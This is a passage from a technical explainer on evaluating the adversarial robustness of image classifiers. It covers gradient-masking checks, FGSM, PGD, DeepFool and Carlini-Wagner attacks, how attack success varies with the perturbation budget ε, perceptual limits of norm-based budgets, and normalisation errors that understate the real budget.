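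All five attacks aimed only to fool CLIP. An attacker who knew about the detector would also try to evade it. VoteAlign's 99.48% is good evidence that it recognises different attacks on the classifier, but it does not come from a white-box test of the classifier and detector together.

### Checks for a broken attack

Some results can't occur if an attack is working properly, so testers can use them as warning signs. Athalye's team listed five.

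An iterated attack should do better than a single-step one because it can follow the gradient as it changes. If FGSM does better, the iterated attack is probably stuck at a local maximum. Steps too small to use the full perturbation budget also make an iterated attack weaker than FGSM, as happened with PGD in the tabular cybersecurity tests, so the tester should raise the step size before attributing the result to the model.

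A white-box attack should also beat transfer and query attacks, because the attacker has more information. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading. This warning sign was present in the original tests of thermometer encoding, where accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack and 67% under a transfer attack. A small reversal is weaker evidence. For example, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.56%, while each version of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. That may mean only that the gradient search fell slightly short of the strongest perturbations.

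Attack success should approach 100% as ε grows. At ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so the classifier must give them all the same label. At ε = 1, the attacker can swap in any picture. If a classifier still looks accurate there, like the ballot network at 100%, the cause is probably zero gradients or a bug in the attack code.

A larger budget should also never lower the success rate. In the ballot study, a VGG-16 attacked with the cross-entropy loss had an accuracy of 0% at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, which can only be a failure of the attack. The remaining check is to try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget on pictures where the gradient attack failed. If any of them fools the model, the gradient attack has missed an adversarial example.

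Passing all five checks does not rule out gradient masking. Athalye's team warned that their list might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic's team studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs miss some cases where the apparent robustness comes from obfuscated gradients.

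## How attack success changes with the budget

Every correctly classified image has a minimal perturbation, the smallest change in a given norm that makes the model misclassify it. An attack with budget ε can succeed only on images whose minimal perturbation is at most ε. A perfect attack would succeed on all of them, so its success rate at ε would be their share of the correctly classified images.

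Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, and their minimal L∞ perturbations are 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 2.5 and 6, in units of 1/255.

| ε | Minimal perturbations within the budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.3, 0.8 | 40% |
| 2/255 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.1 | 60% |
| 4/255 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 2.5 | 80% |
| 8/255 | all five | 100% |

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the same relationship in terms of robust accuracy. If $d_i$ is the minimal perturbation of image $i$ and there are $N$ images,

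$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack has $d_i = 0$, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy. A real attack may find a change larger than the smallest one that works, but never a smaller one, so a measured curve lies on or above the true curve.

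The area under the curve equals the average minimal perturbation, because each image adds $1/N$ to the height until ε reaches $d_i$. For the five images the area is 2.14/255, and the image at 6/255 accounts for more than half of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* uses this area to compare attacks on the same model, where a smaller area means a stronger attack.

### Why a larger budget can make a real attack worse

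An ideal attack never does worse at a larger budget, because every perturbation with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_1$ is still available at any $\varepsilon_2 > \varepsilon_1$. FGSM can do worse because it tries only one corner of the box of allowed perturbations at each budget. If the line through these corners enters the region of a wrong class and then returns to that of the correct class, the attack succeeds at a small ε and fails at a larger one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool a network on some images even at very large ε.

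*SORA* (2026), a study of ways to train networks on attacked images with little computation, reports an extreme case of FGSM succeeding less often at a larger budget. One network, trained on FGSM examples, was 38.17% accurate under FGSM at 3/255 and 91.33% accurate at 5/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.19% and 0.04% at the same budgets. Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial example within 3/255, and the FGSM step at 5/255 missed most of them.

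PGD can stop anywhere in the box, so its success rate drops much less often as ε grows. But changing ε also changes the random start, and usually the step size, and the new path may end at a worse local maximum. On the same network, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.04% at 9/255 to 0.07% at 13/255, which could not happen with a perfect attack. If the tester keeps the step size and the number of steps fixed as the box grows, PGD eventually can't reach its outer parts, and the curve flattens.

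Testers can avoid such reversals by counting an image as broken at ε if the attack broke it at any smaller budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on the budget for each image, which takes fewer runs than attacking at every ε. Five runs can narrow the threshold from a range of 0 to 16/255 to an interval of half a grey level. The search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at all larger ones. This isn't always true of FGSM, so the search can return the wrong threshold.

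### Estimating the minimal perturbation from one gradient

The linear approximation behind FGSM also gives a quick estimate of an image's minimal perturbation. Let $m(x)$ be the margin of the correct class. For a small change,

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Under an L∞ budget, the lowest value the sum can take is $-\varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$, for the same reason as in the derivation of FGSM. The approximate margin reaches zero, and the label changes, at about

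$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1}$$

In the three-pixel harbour classifier, the margin is 0.7 and its gradient is (30, −20, 0), whose absolute values sum to 50. The estimate is therefore 0.7/50 = 0.014, or about 3.6 grey levels, and it is exact because the classifier is linear.

With more than two classes, the easiest wrong class to reach may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose one wrong class trails the correct class by 2 points, and the gradient of that gap has an L1 norm of 100, while another trails by 3 points with a norm of 300. Dividing each gap by its gradient norm gives estimated distances of 0.02 and 0.01, so the class with the lower score is nearer. Finding the nearest class therefore requires computing this ratio for every wrong class and taking the smallest.

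Multiplying all the scores by 200 multiplies both the margin and its gradient by 200, so the estimate stays the same. The estimate therefore avoids the vanishing gradients that can stop an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but it can be misleading in other ways.

The slope of the margin may change before the image reaches the boundary, so the true threshold can lie on either side of the estimate. For example, if brightening one pixel by a small δ gives a margin of $0.1 - 5\delta$, the estimated threshold is 0.02. If a ReLU unit adds $15\max(0, \delta - 0.01)$ to the margin, the margin never falls below 0.05 and brightening the pixel never changes the label. If the unit subtracts that term instead, the margin reaches zero at $\delta = 0.0125$.

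The formula also ignores the valid range of pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, and the attacker can't darken them further. The L1 norm therefore includes derivatives the attacker can't use, which makes the estimate too small. If a layer makes every derivative zero, as thermometer encoding does almost everywhere, the estimate is infinite even though adversarial examples exist.

For ordinary networks and very small budgets, the linear term seems to explain most of an attack's effect. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels. A network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of its loss gradient, however they had trained it. This result is weaker support for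 using the linear estimate at 8/255, because the gradient can change more over a larger perturbation.

### Searching for the smallest change

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies this kind of estimate repeatedly. In its L∞ form it works as follows:

1. At the current image, compute the score gap between the original label and every other class, and the gradient of each gap.
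2. Divide each gap by the L1 norm of its gradient, and pick the class with the smallest ratio.
3. Move every pixel value by that ratio, in the direction that closes the gap.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1.

For the L2 norm, DeepFool divides by the gradient's L2 norm instead and moves along the gradient itself. The search usually takes fewer than three rounds. It can stop exactly on the boundary, so the attack then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest change.

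Measured in the L∞ norm, DeepFool's changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were between a third and a half the size of FGSM's. The comparison favors DeepFool, however, because its figure is the average of a separate minimal change for each image, while FGSM's is the single ε that fools the network on 90% of images. For the five images above, the average minimal change is 2.14/255, but a single budget must be 6/255 to cover at least 90% of them. The same perfect attack would therefore look almost three times worse if reported in FGSM's way rather than DeepFool's.

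Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the change into the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

The function $f$ is zero once the target class $t$ has the highest score, and from then on the attack only shrinks the change. The constant $c$ sets the balance between reducing $f$ and keeping the change small. In a test on MNIST with the L2 norm, attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while attacks with $c$ above 1 always succeeded but made unnecessarily large changes. The attack therefore searches for the smallest $c$ that works. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

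The L2 attack keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as $(\tanh(w)+1)/2$ and optimising $w$ instead.

The L∞ norm is hard to minimize by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent shrinks that entry until another becomes the largest, and ends up alternating between the two. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every entry above a threshold. Whenever all the entries fall below the threshold, the attack lowers it by 10% and continues.

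They compared this attack with FGSM and BIM on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. For FGSM and BIM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table gives the average L∞ size of the successful perturbations on the 0-to-1 scale, with the success rate in brackets.

| Goal | Carlini–Wagner | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
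| A random target class | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| The least likely class | 0.01 (100%) | 0.03 (98%) | – (0%) |

All three attacks needed a perturbation of about one grey level on average when any wrong label counted as success. FGSM succeeded on every image because the search could choose a suitable ε for each. It was nearly useless for targeting a chosen class, since a step along a single gradient seldom reaches a distant region.

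Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels can undo very small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded each attacked image and checked whether the attack still worked. If it failed, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again. They report that on ImageNet they could produce any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

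The same L∞ budget allows a much larger L2 change in a larger image. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to about 12.2 in a 224×224 colour image, compared with about 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 image. Researchers disagree about whether this makes larger images more vulnerable.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues assumed a fixed average weight magnitude, which makes the effect of a sign step grow in proportion to the number of pixel values, $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this by accounting for how weights are set before training. Designers draw the weights at random with a variance proportional to $1/d$, so that the scores have the same typical size for any size of image. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the absolute values of $d$ such weights add up to about $\sqrt{d}$. A sign step of size $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the score by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, while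 the typical size of the score stays the same.

An image 224 pixels square has 49 times as many values as one 32 pixels square. If the effect of a given ε grows with the square root of the number of values, it should be seven times as large on the larger image, and the minimal perturbation should be a seventh of the size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this scaling for untrained deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. The proof does not cover trained networks or networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

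Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. They copied each pixel into a block, so the larger images contained no new information. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and the networks became more vulnerable, although their clean accuracy was the same at every size. The dependence was much the same for photographs shrunk from 256 pixels a side. They concluded that the classifiers were responsible for the increased vulnerability, since the data had not become harder.

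Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked instead what the best possible classifier could achieve. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by copying pixels does not change this limit in any meaningful way. The reasoning runs in both directions:

- Copying each pixel into a $b$-by-$b$ block multiplies the L2 length of any change by $b$. An adversarial change of length ε for the small digit thus becomes one of length $b\varepsilon$ for the enlarged digit.
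- A classifier for enlarged digits can average each block back to one pixel and then use a classifier for small digits. Averaging divides the L2 length of a change by at least $b$, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack than the small ones.

The change per pixel stays the same in both cases. Their experiments matched this limit only for networks trained on attacked images. Those networks tolerated an L2 change about twice as large each time the image's side length doubled, while ordinary networks became far more vulnerable on enlarged digits. The two groups agree that ordinary training produces the weakness.

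Shafahi and colleagues then compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack, with or without training on attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so digits occupy a small part of the space of possible images, while photographs are more spread out. This single comparison can't separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences between digits and photographs, but it does show that the number of pixels alone doesn't explain the result.

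The same paper gives a theorem about this spread. Let $U$ be the highest probability density of a class over all possible settings of the pixels. If a classifier assigns the class no more than half of those settings, a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

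in the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected. For pure random noise $U$ is 1, so at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%, however many pixels there are. Real photographs are much more concentrated. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how concentrated their three image collections were, the bound came out below zero, which makes it useless for such images.

Larger images were nevertheless easier to attack in their experiments. They ran PGD with small steps and a very large budget, stopped each attack at the first wrong label, and recorded the size of change that was enough to cause an error on 90% of the images. The table gives their results for ordinarily trained networks on photographs of 30 kinds of food, converted to the root-mean-square change per pixel value in grey levels.

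| Network | 64 pixels a side | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| EfficientNet | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CLIP with an added classifier | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The change needed for a successful attack shrank by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 from the smallest image size to the largest. This is a smaller effect than the factor of 6.25 predicted by the square-root rule, though in the same direction. The CLIP model resizes every picture to 224 pixels a side, so a larger picture gives the attacker more values to change without giving the network more inputs. Larger versions of a photograph also contain finer detail, so size and complexity increased together here. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks.

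### Measured curves

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 grey levels. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest ε. Accuracy stayed about level until ε = 32, then fell slowly to nearly zero at 128. FGSM's successes at the largest budgets mean little, because changes that large make the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. BIM did better than FGSM below about ε = 48, then stopped improving. The least-likely-class attack fooled the network on most images even at a small ε.

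Exact figures are available for the digital files from their printing experiment, which used random samples of 102 images. Clean accuracy on these samples ranged from 71.6% to 85.3%, and the table shows accuracy under attack.

| ε (grey levels) | FGSM | BIM | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |

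With samples this small, a figure near 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the rises and falls in the FGSM column are probably due to chance. The gap between BIM and the least-likely-class attack at budgets of 8 and 16 is too large to be chance. An ideal untargeted attack can't do worse than a targeted one, since any image classified as the target class is misclassified. BIM must therefore have missed adversarial examples for about a quarter of the images. Vanishing gradients are a likely reason. When the network is very confident, they affect BIM, but the gradient for the least likely class stays large.

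Under stronger attacks, an ordinary network fails at small budgets. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD. The network's error rate was 60% at a budget of 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255, so almost all of the increase occurred by 4/255.

Networks that resist attack lose accuracy over a wider range of budgets, and FGSM gradually becomes weaker than PGD across that range. For a network trained on ten-step PGD examples, *SORA* reports an accuracy of 70.87% under FGSM and 70.50% under PGD at 3/255. The gap grew to 4.9 percentage points at 9/255 and 14.5 points at 17/255, where accuracy was 31.47% under FGSM and 16.96% under PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning Swin and ViT models,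 two kinds of vision transformer. FGSM and seven-step PGD produced similar perturbations at small budgets. As the budget grew, the perturbations became less alike and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD.

Attack success can also rise slowly with the budget because the test is weak. *DRIFT* (2025) reports the following accuracies for a ViT-B/16 with a defence that filters the image, when PGD does not account for the defence.

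| ε | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.13% | 74.66% | 68.25% | 62.96% | 58.62% |

A tenfold increase in the budget lowers accuracy by only 17.5 percentage points. *DRIFT* describes these figures as an upper bound on robustness and separately tests attacks that, unlike these, account for the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero, which would help show whether the attack is failing here.

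How quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested image-compression defences on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. With the better defences, accuracy was almost constant across budgets on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On 1,000 images from the full thousand-class task, accuracy with the same defences fell noticeably more as ε grew. With 999 wrong classes instead of nine, an image is more likely to be close to one of them.

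### Curves that cross

Suppose a second classifier labels the same five images correctly, with a minimal perturbation of 1.5/255 for each. At ε = 1/255, a perfect attack succeeds on two of the five images against the first classifier and on none against the second. At 2/255, it succeeds on three against the first and on all five against the second. The second classifier therefore looks more robust if tested only at 1/255, but less robust if tested only at 2/255.

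Risse and colleagues found such crossings among published CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for two networks, one trained on attacked images and the other with a robust loss, a training objective that penalises vulnerability directly.

| ε | Trained on attacked images | Trained with a robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% |

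All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues also proved that the order of two classifiers by robustness can change any number of times as the budget changes. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that the first is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other.

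The ranking of more recent networks can also change as the budget grows. *SORA* reports that a network trained with a low-compute method called ATAS had 74.26% accuracy under PGD at 3/255, compared with 70.50% for the network trained on ten-step PGD. The ATAS network was less accurate at larger budgets, with 60.83% against 63.10% at 5/255 and 6.21% against 16.96% at 17/255.

Accuracy at a single budget also doesn't show how close a model is to a steep drop. One Fashion-MNIST network that Durgule tested had 72.98% robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, the budget used to train it, and 8.35% at ε = 0.2. Risse and colleagues noticed that some curves bend near the training budget, and suggest that training may push the decision boundary just beyond the perturbation size that the test will use.

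*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting robustness as a curve over ε, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added a second curve, of accuracy against the number of attack steps. The second curve distinguishes a defence that fails after 10 steps from one that fails only after 100, even though accuracy ends at zero for both. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 still gave results for only one budget.

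Public rankings of robust models still use one budget per norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, all ten of the ImageNet models they compared moved by at least two places under the L∞ norm, and 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2. To measure whole curves, they run several minimal-perturbation attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. They then rank models by the total gap, over the whole range of ε, between each model's curve and the best robust accuracy any model achieves at each ε. This avoids choosing a single ε, but the total can still favour a model that does well only at budgets of no practical interest.

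## Choosing and stating a budget

Most testers use the customary L∞ budget for the dataset rather than working one out for their own images, so that readers can compare the result with earlier ones. The last column of the table gives the L2 norm of a change that shifts every pixel value by the full ε, assuming 224×224 images for ImageNet and CLIP.

| Images | Customary ε | In grey levels | Example | Longest L2 change |
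|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 | Djilani and colleagues | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, with CLIP | 3/255 | 3 | Wan and Yang | 4.6 |

### Where the customary values came from

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 values go back to Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested networks at those budgets in 2017 and invited other researchers to attack them, requiring the same ε. They gave the MNIST budget as 0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and the CIFAR-10 budget as 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. Entering 8 in software that expects the 0-to-1 scale puts no limit on the attack, and entering 0.3 in software that expects the 0-to-255 scale limits each pixel's change to less than a third of a grey level.

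Neither number came from measurements of human vision. Mądry's group adopted the L∞ ball from Goodfellow and colleagues as a "natural notion" of a small change and left better measures of visual similarity to future research. The 2014 argument that people can still read perturbed MNIST digits does not apply to photographs.

The choice of L∞ over other norms is somewhat better founded, though the evidence also comes from digit images. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) wanted a norm under which a noisy copy of a digit is closer to the original than a different digit is. He searched MNIST for close pairs with different labels and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L2. Shifting every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 produces a copy 8.4 away, so the 9 is the smaller change under L2. In L∞, the 9 is 0.996 away and the copy only 0.3. Goodfellow conceded that other norms can do better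 on other examples.

ImageNet budgets have tended to shrink. Kurakin and colleagues used 16/255 and more in 2016, Carlini and colleagues took 8/255 as their example in 2019, and Djilani and colleagues used 4/255 in 2024. A likely reason is that good defences can't be told from bad ones when the budget is so large that every network scores close to zero.

Researchers also reuse budgets out of habit when they move to a different kind of image. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, used 8/255 for all five attacks that need a budget, both on a 200-class set of small photographs and on photographs of road surfaces. Using the same budget makes the attacks easy to compare, but this value was first used for 32-pixel images of animals and vehicles and has no special meaning for road surfaces.

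### Limits that follow from the pixels

If an attack raises a pixel value from 102 to 102.4, saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds the value back to 102. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a grey level, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale. Papernot and colleagues point out that such changes can still fool a model that accepts 32-bit numbers. A tester who passes 32-bit values straight to the network may therefore count successes that no 8-bit file could reproduce.

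Rounding can also break the budget. At ε = 0.7/255, saving the image can round a change of 0.7 grey levels up to a whole level. A whole-number budget such as 4/255 avoids this, because a change of at most four levels rounds to at most four. Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, so a pixel that starts at 102 stays at 102 if the attack raises it to 102.9, but falls to 101 if the attack lowers it to 101.9. These examples assume that the original values were whole grey levels, which is no longer true if the program has resized the image.

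At the large end of the range, an attacker with ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn every picture plain grey, so robust accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

The same argument applies to any two pictures with different labels. If none of their pixel values differ by more than 2ε, the attacker can turn both into the picture halfway between them, and the classifier must get at least one wrong. Perfect robust accuracy is therefore impossible at some ε below 0.5 if the dataset contains two similar pictures in different classes.

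People stop recognising images at smaller perturbations than that. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise with an L∞ norm of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. They offer these figures as rough guides for spotting a broken attack. The CIFAR-10 figure is more than six times the customary budget of 8/255, so it doesn't settle whether that budget is appropriate.

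### What people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that Lp-norms do not reliably measure how similar two images look to people. Images that are close in the norm can look different, and images that look alike can be far apart in it.

In the study, 399 people labeled images. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to mislead only the network, and some saw images altered to mislead both people and the network. The changes in the two altered sets were about the same size. For the L∞ test, the researchers ran PGD and adjusted the image after every step to raise or lower its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a common measure of how alike two images look. For the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, a team member edited digits by hand. The table shows how often people gave the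 original label.

| Pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Attacked, not meant to mislead people | Attacked, meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is striking because changing about 35 well-chosen pixels out of 784 was enough to turn one digit into another. The L∞ result is less informative about the customary budget of 8/255, because it used a threshold of 0.1, more than three times as large. Sharif and colleagues took that value from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed pixels rather than to the 0-to-1 scale used in the new experiment. Sharif and colleagues also concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

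*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that AutoAttack with an L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 produces some "invalid data", images that no longer fit their original label. If so, some of the errors counted against networks are not really errors, and the networks are closer to human performance than their scores suggest. However, the human study had only three participants, so its estimate of how many images are affected is not very reliable.

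Norm-based budgets also exclude changes that people hardly notice. Sharif and colleagues measured two small images that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Each was at least 0.87 from its original in L∞ and 15.83 in L2, far outside any customary budget, although it clearly showed the same animal. Networks trained to withstand small L∞ changes can still fail on such images.

### Changes that alter the true label

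On MNIST the problem occurs at the customary budget itself. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that make people see a different digit. Their automated attack worked as follows:

1. Take a test digit, and collect MNIST images of other digits.
2. Rotate and shift those images slightly, which leaves their labels unchanged.
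3. Pick the one that comes closest to the original, and use it to build a change within the budget.
4. Show the result to several people, and count a success if more than 70% agree on a new label.

At ε = 0.3, automated changes succeeded for 21% of digits and changes made by hand succeeded for 26%. At ε = 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%. People never relabeled the unaltered digits.

If a perturbation changes which digit people see, a classifier that keeps its original answer counts as robust, although people would call the answer wrong. Mądry's MNIST network kept an accuracy of about 88% at ε = 0.3 under the strongest attacks. If 26% of digits can be changed so that people read them as something else, the two shares add up to 114%, so the network would give the old label to a picture that now shows a different digit in at least 14% of cases. This is a rough estimate, because the 26%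 is a manual figure from a sample of only about 100 digits and the 88% may be slightly too high.

The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change up to 0.4 could alter its answer. Tramèr and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but keeping the same answer is a mistake when the change makes people see a different digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already found that networks with more resistance to ordinary attacks agree with people less often on digits like these.

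No single perturbation budget ε suits every image, because the distance to the nearest image with a different true label varies. If ε is smaller than that distance, the network may still fail on larger changes that preserve the true label. If ε is larger, training for robustness teaches the network to ignore changes that alter the true label.

A better measure of distance would help, but it is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always places images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

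Researchers have proposed imperfect substitutes for norms. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of attacked images and compared fifteen image-quality measures that might replace them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets the budget in LPIPS, which compares how a trained network's internal units respond to two pictures. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, was higher between photographs of two different animals (0.89) than between one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it (0.77). LPIPS depends on a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool the measure as well as the classifier.

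### What real attackers may do

Even a budget that perfectly matched the limits of human sight would be realistic for few attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example.

People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border. Spammers can draw an advertisement from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original image. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

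An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to change it, because they can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier, even if they raise robust accuracy.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried changes that were not small but left the digit readable. They reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 0% by altering only background pixels more than two pixels from the ink. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle required no access to the weights and caused an error within six attempts half the time.

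Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the L∞ budget in 2014, co-wrote this criticism. According to it, he and his colleagues meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions so far mostly train directly against the norm and do not seem to carry over.

Carlini and colleagues defend norm balls as a minimum test for any network that will face a less restricted attacker. Stating the norm and ε also makes a robustness claim falsifiable, because anyone can look for a counterexample and everyone can agree on whether it counts.

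Searching for worst-case inputs can be justified even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. The search also measures how far machines fall short of people, who do not usually mistake a panda for a gibbon because of faint noise.

This is a good reason to take a successful attack at a small ε seriously, but a weaker reason to trust high robust accuracy, which shows only that a network meets a minimum requirement. The argument also holds only if the budget is too small to change an image's true label. That is probably true of 8/255 for most photographs, but not of 0.3 on MNIST.

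### When software applies ε to normalised pixels

A well-chosen budget is no use if the attack applies it on the wrong scale. Most image networks do not receive pixel values from 0 to 1. The software first normalises each colour channel by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the attacker changes $x$ by δ, the mean cancels and the normalised input $\hat{x}$ changes by δ/σ. A budget of ε on the normalised scale is therefore a budget of σε on the pixel scale.

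Suppose σ is 0.225, and a tester sets ε = 0.03 in code that attacks the normalised values. The tester believes the budget is 0.03 × 255, or about 7.7 grey levels, but the attack can change a pixel by at most 0.03 × 0.225 = 0.00675, or about 1.7 grey levels. The actual budget is less than a quarter of the stated one, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

The tester has to divide the intended budget by σ, which gives 0.03/0.225 = 0.133 on the normalised scale. The table shows the same conversion for three common budgets.

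| Intended ε | Correct ε on the normalised scale | Real budget without conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.035 | 0.45/255 |
| 4/255 | 0.070 | 0.90/255 |
| 8/255 | 0.139 | 1.80/255 |

In the first row, the unconverted attack changes each pixel by less than half a grey level, so saving the images as 8-bit files would erase it.

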